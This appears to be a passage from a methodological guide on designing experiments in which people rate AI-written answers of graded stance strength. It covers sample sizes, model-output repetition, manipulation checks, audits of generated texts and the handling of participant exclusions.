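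Using only ten texts per level also limits what a study can detect. *Replicating Studies* points out that the chance of detecting a real effect usually doesn't approach 100% as the number of participants grows. In the example, a study with ten texts per level would detect a true difference of 0.4 points only about 40% of the time, even with unlimited raters. It would need about 26 texts per level to reach 80%.

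The text variance here is an assumption, but a pilot can estimate it. If ten answers at one level get 50 ratings each, the researcher calculates the variance of the ten averages and subtracts the part due to raters, which is 2.25/50 = 0.045. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.5, the true value could be from about 0.3 to 1.0.

### The analysis has to include the texts

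Even a study with many texts can produce too many false positives if the analysis ignores which text each person rated. Suppose stance has no effect. With one text per level, an ordinary test on the 1,000 ratings would put the standard error at about 0.09 when it is really 0.71, and would find a significant difference in 79% of studies instead of the intended 5%. With ten texts per level, it would still find one in about 42% of studies. These figures are in line with *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, in which Forster and Dickinson found in simulations that the error rate of such tests can, in extreme cases, be ten or more times the intended rate.

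*Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between answers together. If each rater sees only one answer, a simpler test works nearly as well. It averages the ratings of each answer, then compares the ten averages at one level with the ten at the other. This test is impossible with only one answer per level, because the variation among answers at the same level can't be estimated.

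*The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* finds that using several texts in one study is more dependable, efficient and practical than having other researchers repeat a single-text study with new texts and combining the results. By the formula, ten studies with one text per level and 50 ratings per text would be as precise as one study with ten texts per level, but only if someone ran all ten in the same way and published every result.

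### What matching removes and what it leaves

The formula assumes that the answers at each level were written independently. When a ladder is made by editing one base answer, all five versions share that answer's peculiarities, so the peculiarities cancel out when the researcher compares levels.

If the versions share 80% of the text variance, only 0.05 of the original 0.25 still contributes to the standard error, which falls from 0.71 to 0.33 with one base answer and from 0.24 to 0.14 with ten. Matching therefore reduces the error nearly as much as adding several texts would, and it takes much less work.

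Schuurman (2011), in a seminar on this debate, summarises an argument by Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful matching makes Clark's correction unnecessary. They argue that researchers don't pick materials at random for each condition, so differences between the materials cause less bias than Clark's method assumes. This is a good argument for matching, but not for using a single base answer. Adding "beyond any doubt" may lower approval more in an answer that admits problems for hospitals than in one that lists only benefits. A researcher with one base answer would measure only one of these effects and could mistake it for the general effect.

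Matching also can't remove quirks of the wording used to set the level. If all ten level-5 answers contain "beyond any doubt", the study tests only one phrase at that level, and raters may find it pompous. Suppose the effects of equally strong phrases on ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2. Using one phrase per level would then raise the standard error for ten matched answers from 0.14 to 0.31, while using five would raise it only to 0.19. Researchers have to confirm in the pretest that the phrases at each level are about equally strong.

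### Are ten outputs from one model ten texts?

A researcher can get ten answers for a level by sending the same instruction to the same model ten times. Whether they count as ten independent answers depends on what the results should apply to. If the study is about that model and that instruction, they do, because each answer is a separate draw from what the model would write. If the study is about AI answers in general, the researcher has sampled only one model and one instruction, and the ten answers may share habits that other models don't have.

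In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers to the same request are. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings, using a score close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2.

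Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request always share a topic and usually a format. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8, about two to three times that share. Some of the similarity comes from the shared request, but real repetition remains. Neither study has a human comparison group, so we can't rule out that people repeat themselves too.

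On political and social questions, *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays by human writers in 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because each model counted only once per debate, with the argument that best represented its essays, and because newspaper editors presumably invite people who will disagree. But the models also repeated each other's supporting reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, 9.1% of the models' reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'.

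Repetition does the most harm to a ladder when it affects only one level. If a model mentions lower carbon emissions in all ten level-5 answers and in none of the level-3 answers, averaging the ten answers won't remove the effect of that argument. If it mentions emissions at every level, the effect largely cancels, but the results then apply only to answers that use this argument.

Let *ρ* be the share of the text variance that is common to all of a model's answers at one level but not to its answers at other levels. Then *k* outputs from that model are worth

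*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent texts. The table applies this to ten answers per level, assuming that different models have unrelated habits.

| Source of the ten answers | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 10 answers | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 models, 5 answers each | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 models, 2 answers each | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 models, 1 answer each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

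With *ρ* = 0.3, the standard error in the original example is 0.44 for ten answers from one model and 0.27 for ten answers from five models. Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for ratings of AI answers. It can't be calculated from embedding similarity, because two answers can have nearly the same content and still get different ratings. Estimating *ρ* requires ratings of several answers from each of several models.

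### Varying models, authors and prompts

Adding models helps more than adding outputs from the same model, but five models probably help less than the table suggests, because answers from different models also resemble each other. Each model should write every level, as explained in the section on writing and editing.

A study can also check whether its result depends on the model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models tried to persuade people to choose sponsored products, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. But when the models had to persuade subtly, the share of people who chose a sponsored product ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% across models. With a range that wide, the lack of significance doesn't show that the models were equally persuasive.

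Human authors raise the same problem, as Lukk acknowledged for FairFund-Bench, so two or three writers who each write answers at every level are better than one. Using both people and models adds more variety, as long as the mix is the same at every level.

Rewording the instruction takes less work, but may add less variety than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues prompted 15 models for metaphors with a plain prompt and five reworded ones, such as one with a request to avoid clichés. The rewordings made the embeddings more varied, but the number of ideas, as labelled by a model, did not clearly increase. The effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, was 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the two strongest rewordings, a difference that could easily be chance. The median length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original, so a reworded instruction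 needs a word limit.

Asking a model for a diverse set of essays had a larger effect in Kim and colleagues' study. Depending on the model, 45% to 82% of the main arguments were then unique. But the share of essays that supported the debate's proposition also fell from 56.1% to 49.6%, so a request for variety has to specify which side the answer should take.

It is safer to give the model different reasons for each base answer. One base answer on the four-day week could cover rest and meetings, another childcare and commuting, and a third recruitment and energy bills. Each ladder would keep its own reasons at all five levels. Describing different imaginary authors to the model is probably not enough. When Kim and colleagues gave a model the main argument, biography and tone of different human writers, only 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique.

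### Choosing a number

For a study of one question, ten base answers with five versions each are a reasonable target. Five models or authors could each write two of these sets. All 50 answers need a pretest. If ratings of perceived extremity have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 0–100 scale, 50 readers per answer give a margin of error of about 5.5 points for each answer and about 1.8 points for the average of the ten answers at a level.

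A study of 20 questions with one ladder per question has 20 answers per level. With 25 ratings per answer and the matching assumed above, the standard error is about 0.12 for the average effect across all questions. For any single question it is about 0.53, so the study can't show whether people mind a firm stance more on gun control than on the minimum wage. Even with many more raters, a difference between those two questions could come from the particular answers written for them. A researcher who wants to compare questions therefore needs several ladders per question, and may have to include fewer questions as a result.

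## How can a study check that participants perceived the intended strength?

It is usually better to ask one group of participants how strong an answer seemed and another group whether they approve of it, with both groups joining the study at the same time and reading the same texts. If the same people answer both questions, being asked about strength can distort their approval ratings, and their approval can affect how strong they say the answer seemed.

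A pretest isn't quite enough, because participants in the main study may skim the answer on a phone, hold different opinions from the pretest panel, or see the wrong version due to a programming error.

### Four kinds of check

| | Who does it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | Separate readers, before the study | Where readers place each answer | Whether the main participants read carefully and saw the right text |
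| Manipulation check | Usually the main participants | Whether they perceived the levels as different | Whether something else, such as rudeness, caused the ratings |
| Attention check | The main participants | Whether they read a particular instruction or passage | How strong the answer seemed to them |
| Audit of delivered texts | The researcher, independent readers or a judge model | Whether participants received the intended text | How participants perceived it |

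Suppose a software error shows the level-3 answer to everyone assigned to level 5. The pretest found nothing wrong, and careful participants still pass the attention check. The manipulation check shows that participants perceive "level 5" as no stronger than level 3, but only the audit identifies the software error as the cause.

Passing an attention check is only weak evidence that a participant read the AI answer carefully. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a well-known check that seems to ask which sports people play, but has a long introduction that tells them to click on something else. Over 30% of participants failed it in the study that introduced it. But in a survey with four such questions, passing one correlated with passing another at only 0.38 to 0.46, so someone who passes may still skim the AI answer. In another experiment,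 people reasoned more reflectively after passing such a question. Participants who have just seen one might therefore read an AI answer more critically than ordinary users would.

### Is a check on perception necessary?

O'Keefe argues in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (2003) that researchers don't need participants to confirm a feature of the text. In his example, if participants in a study of message length fail to notice that one message is longer, nobody would conclude that the researcher had miscounted the words. Similarly, whether an answer about the minimum wage contains "Without question" doesn't depend on what participants think.

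O'Keefe accepts that some definitions require a check. If a "strong fear appeal" means a message that frightens people more, the researcher has to measure fear. But a writer would then learn only that frightening messages persuade people, not how to write one, so O'Keefe prefers to define messages by their text.

Many researchers still expect a manipulation check. Hauser and colleagues report that more than 75% of the social psychologists surveyed by Fayant, Sigall and colleagues in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* considered a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. The usual argument is that experimenters can be wrong about how a text affects people.

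Fayant and colleagues argue that, except in rare circumstances such as pilot testing, a check doesn't help researchers decide whether they manipulated the right thing. They also argue that it can't rule out other explanations. For example, participants may correctly rate level 5 as the strongest answer but disapprove of it because it is rude.

Whether a study needs a check depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

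| Claim | What the study has to measure |
|---|---|
| Adding "without question" lowers approval. | Approval of the answer with and without the phrase |
| People approve less of answers that seem more extreme to them. | Approval and perceived extremity |
| Adding "without question" lowers approval because the answer seems more extreme. | Approval and perceived extremity, plus evidence against other explanations |

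O'Keefe is right about the first claim. If participants overlook the phrase and approval stays the same, that is still a valid result about the phrase. The other two claims concern perception, so the researcher has to measure perception. A study that plots approval against perceived extremity has to measure it too. The pretest supplies the positions for that plot, and a check during the study shows whether they still hold.

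The third claim remains uncertain even with a good check. Hauser and colleagues point out that a check and an outcome are only correlated, even in a randomised experiment. A participant who distrusts AI may call an answer extreme and also disapprove of it, without either judgement causing the other.

O'Keefe also thinks that researchers waste the data from their checks. Several studies of guilt appeals reported that a message made people feel guilty and whether it persuaded them, but not whether the people who felt guiltier were more persuaded. A study of stance intensity should report how approval varies with perceived extremity.

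A check that succeeds on average can also hide differences between people. Such checks encourage the assumption that everyone responds to the same material alike, which Tao and Bucy (2007) criticise in *Conceptualizing media stimuli in experimental research*. This is another reason to report results for supporters and opponents separately.

### Should the check come before or after the rating?

Hauser and colleagues looked at 614 articles published in five psychology journals in 2015 and early 2016. A third of the articles (204) included a manipulation check. In 180 of these, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its position affected the results.

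A check can remove an effect or create one. In one experiment that Hauser and colleagues describe, making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life, but not if the researchers first asked them about their feelings. In other research, how easily people recalled something affected their judgements only if they had first rated how easy the recall was.

If participants have to say how strongly an answer favours the four-day week before they rate their approval, they may search it for strong wording and then mark it down for what they find. Chatbot users don't usually read that way. If the check comes after the approval rating, someone who has just given an answer 10 out of 100 may call it extreme to justify the low score. Hauser and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person infers their own anger from having punished someone.

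The researcher can test for these effects by asking half the participants about strength first and the other half about approval first. Each person's first reply is unaffected by the other question. If only the first replies are trustworthy, the second question is mostly useful for detecting the problem, and asking each person only one question is simpler.

Hauser and colleagues recommend doing the check in a pilot study, shortly before the main experiment and with similar participants. With graded answers, a researcher can also randomly assign some of the main study's participants to rate strength instead of approval. They come from the same source on the same days as the other participants and see the texts in the same format, so their ratings can show problems that arose after the pilot. Because nobody gives both ratings, the researcher can compare average approval with average perceived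 strength for each answer, but can't relate the two person by person.

If ratings of perceived extremity have a standard deviation of 20 points, 200 ratings per level give a margin of error of about 4 points for the difference between two levels. A five-level ladder then needs 1,000 ratings, which 200 people can provide if each rates five answers to different questions.

### Two recent studies of AI conversations

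In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Immediately after the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views.

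| Chatbot | Participants who perceived its stance as intended |
|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | 96.5% |
| Other party, agrees | 81.5% |
| Other party, disagrees | 62.8% |
| Own party, disagrees | 53.6% |
| All participants | 73.4% |

Only about half of the participants recognised disagreement from a chatbot of their own party. Kim and colleagues suggest that its respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. For the same reason, a polite AI answer at level 5 might seem weaker than intended.

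The manipulation did change what people perceived, even though a 53.6% pass rate is close to what guessing between two replies would produce. If everyone who missed the disagreement replied "mostly agree", about 46% thought that a disagreeing chatbot from their own party agreed with them, compared with 97% for an agreeing one. This gap of about 50 points is better evidence about the manipulation than either group's pass rate.

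In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, which tried to correct a misconception they held about economics. Beforehand, some read a light or heavy warning that ChatGPT might be biased against their party. The others were given a general notice about bias or no information.

The study included two checks after the main outcome. Participants first rated ChatGPT's political bias on a five-point scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Later they were asked which bias, if any, the study had mentioned, and 76% to 80% answered correctly. The recall question tests whether people noticed and remembered the warning, while the rating is closer to a test of whether they believed it. Both warnings made Democrats and Republicans more likely to see ChatGPT as biased against their own party.

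Neither study checked whether participants perceived different strengths of stance. Kim and colleagues gave participants only two response options, so mild and fierce disagreement would both count as "disagree". DiGiuseppe and Robison used warnings of two strengths and a response scale that included "weak" and "strong" bias, but they combined these two responses and reported only the share of people who saw any bias against their party.

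The study's main finding was that the light warning reduced persuasion by 23% and the heavy one by 28%. Perhaps participants saw little difference between the warnings, or perhaps they thought ChatGPT was much more biased after the heavy one but resisted it only slightly more. The average bias rating for each warning would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Texts that a model writes during the study

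A pretest can't cover texts that don't exist yet. In Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, 529 people each chose one of four recommended hotels or instant coffees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained each recommendation in a text based on the participant's own preferences. Depending on the condition, the explanations for the two more sustainable options did one of four things:

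- leave out sustainability
- mention it plainly
- present it as a benefit
- say that other customers choose such products.

The prompt required exactly two sentences and at most 50 words, to keep length from varying much between conditions.

Halimeh and colleagues used human evaluation and a judge model to check whether the explanations were factually accurate and followed the intended approach. After participants made their choice, the researchers also asked them how much they agreed that the explanations "sometimes used sustainability considerations to justify the recommendations".

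This question could show whether people noticed the topic, but not whether they noticed how the text presented it, which turned out to matter most. A plain mention of sustainability left choices essentially unchanged, while the share of people who chose a sustainable option rose to 69% when the text presented sustainability as a benefit and to 67% when it referred to other customers. Sustainable options also carried a badge in all three conditions that mentioned sustainability, so some participants may have agreed with the statement because of that. The audit was therefore the only direct check on the difference in presentation.

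A researcher who generates a ladder live should save every text and record its intended level and which participant saw it. People who don't know the intended level can then sort a random sample by strength and look for faults such as unfinished sentences or instructions copied into the answer. If 2% of texts are faulty, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample should include texts from every level, because refusals and softening may be more common at the strongest levels. A judge model can screen the remaining texts, within the limits described earlier.

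The audit is much easier when the answers are written in advance, because the researcher only has to confirm that each participant saw the text the panel had rated and that it displayed properly on phones and computers.

### A check for a five-level ladder

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as success. A reasonable standard has four parts:

1. Participants perceive a difference between each pair of adjacent levels.
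2. The levels are in the intended order.
3. The distances between them are similar to those in the pretest.
4. Ratings of accuracy, clarity and politeness stay about the same across levels.

The following invented results are for a ladder on the four-day week. Separate groups of participants rated approval and the other qualities. Perceived extremity and approval are rated from 0 to 100, and the other qualities from 1 to 7.

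| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived extremity, pretest | 56 | 66 | 75 | 85 | 94 |
| Perceived extremity, main study | 58 | 67 | 74 | 77 | 92 |
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Clarity | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Politeness | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Approval | 70 | 66 | 62 | 61 | 48 |

If each figure for perceived extremity, accuracy, clarity and politeness is an average of 200 ratings, differences between figures have a margin of error of about 4 points on the longer scale and 0.3 points on the shorter one (assuming a standard deviation of 1.5).

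The averages for perceived extremity are in the intended order, but levels 3 and 4 differ by only 3 points, so the study hasn't confirmed that participants could tell them apart. Level 4 is 8 points lower than in the pretest, while the other four levels are within 2 points of their pretest positions.

An audit might find the cause, for instance that most people assigned to level 4 received the level-3 text. The researcher then needs new ratings for level 4. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the analysis should use the main-study position of 77, not the pretest position of 85.

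The conclusion depends on which positions are used. With the pretest positions, approval barely changes between 75 and 85 and then falls by 13 points between 85 and 94, which looks like a sharp threshold. With the main-study positions, approval falls by about half a point per point of extremity up to level 4. At that rate, approval would be about 53 at level 5. It is actually 48, which leaves only 5 points unexplained by the trend.

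Politeness ratings drop by 0.7 between levels 4 and 5, which could account for those 5 points. If supporters of the policy also rate level 5 as less polite than level 4, the level-5 wording probably changed something besides the stance.

For the qualities that should stay the same, the researcher can set the largest acceptable difference, such as 0.5 points, and check that the measured difference plus its margin of error stays below it. Politeness fails this check, but accuracy and clarity pass because their averages differ by at most 0.1 and the true differences are unlikely to exceed 0.4.

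### Why participants who "fail" should stay in the analysis

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only as long as everyone stays in, so dropping people who misjudged the strength of an answer can bias the comparison, even if the manipulation apparently didn't work on them. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn against excluding participants because of something measured after the treatment.

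In this invented example, 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the four-day week rate each answer. Supporters' approval averages 70 and opponents' averages 40 for both the level-1 and level-5 answers, so the answer's strength has no effect on approval. Participants pass the check if they call the level-1 answer mild or the level-5 answer strong.

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who pass | 90 | 60 |
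| Opponents who pass | 45 | 90 |
| Average approval, everyone | 55 | 55 |
| Average approval, only those who pass | 60 | 52 |

Many opponents fail the check at level 1 because even a mild answer seems strong to them, and many supporters fail at level 5 because a strong answer seems reasonable to them. Dropping participants who fail leaves mostly supporters at level 1 and mostly opponents at level 5, which creates a false 8-point fall in approval. This happens even though the overall pass rates are fairly similar, at 68% and 75%.

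Kim and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis, then repeated it with only the 1,456 participants who had perceived the chatbot's stance as intended. The second analysis included nearly everyone whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, but only about half of those whose own-party chatbot disagreed. The table shows effects on affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Each effect is relative to that of an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party.

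| Chatbot | Everyone | Only those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −3.09 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −6.15 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −1.81 |

Kim and colleagues say the effects were larger among participants who passed the check, and they call their main estimates conservative. In this table, only the effect of the agreeing chatbot from the other party was larger. The effect of the disagreeing one shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

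They suggest that the original effect may partly reflect the chatbot's civility. Another possibility is that many of the excluded participants believed a member of the other party had agreed with them, the experience that reduced polarisation most. The restricted analysis can't show which explanation is right, because the groups it compares are no longer random.

The main analysis should therefore include all participants at their assigned levels, and the study should also report the distribution of perceived extremity at each level. It can add a restricted analysis if it reports the number of exclusions per level and warns readers about the limits of what that analysis can show.

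Researchers can safely exclude careless people based on questions asked before the first AI answer. Later exclusions are riskier because the texts could have influenced the behavior that gets people excluded. For example, Halimeh and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks in the questionnaire or whose completion time was more than two standard deviations from the average. Researchers also need to count technical failures in each condition. Kim and colleagues lost 65 people to such failures, between 2.0% and 4.3% per condition, and found no significant difference between the conditions.

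If the claim is about perception, the researcher can keep all participants and divide the change in approval by the change in perceived extremity. On the five-level ladder, approval falls by 8 points between levels 1 and 3 while perceived extremity rises by 16, so approval falls by about half a point for each point of perceived extremity. This calculation assumes that the texts affect approval only by seeming more extreme. That is plausible for levels 1 to 3, where the other ratings hardly change, but not for level 5, which participants also found less polite.
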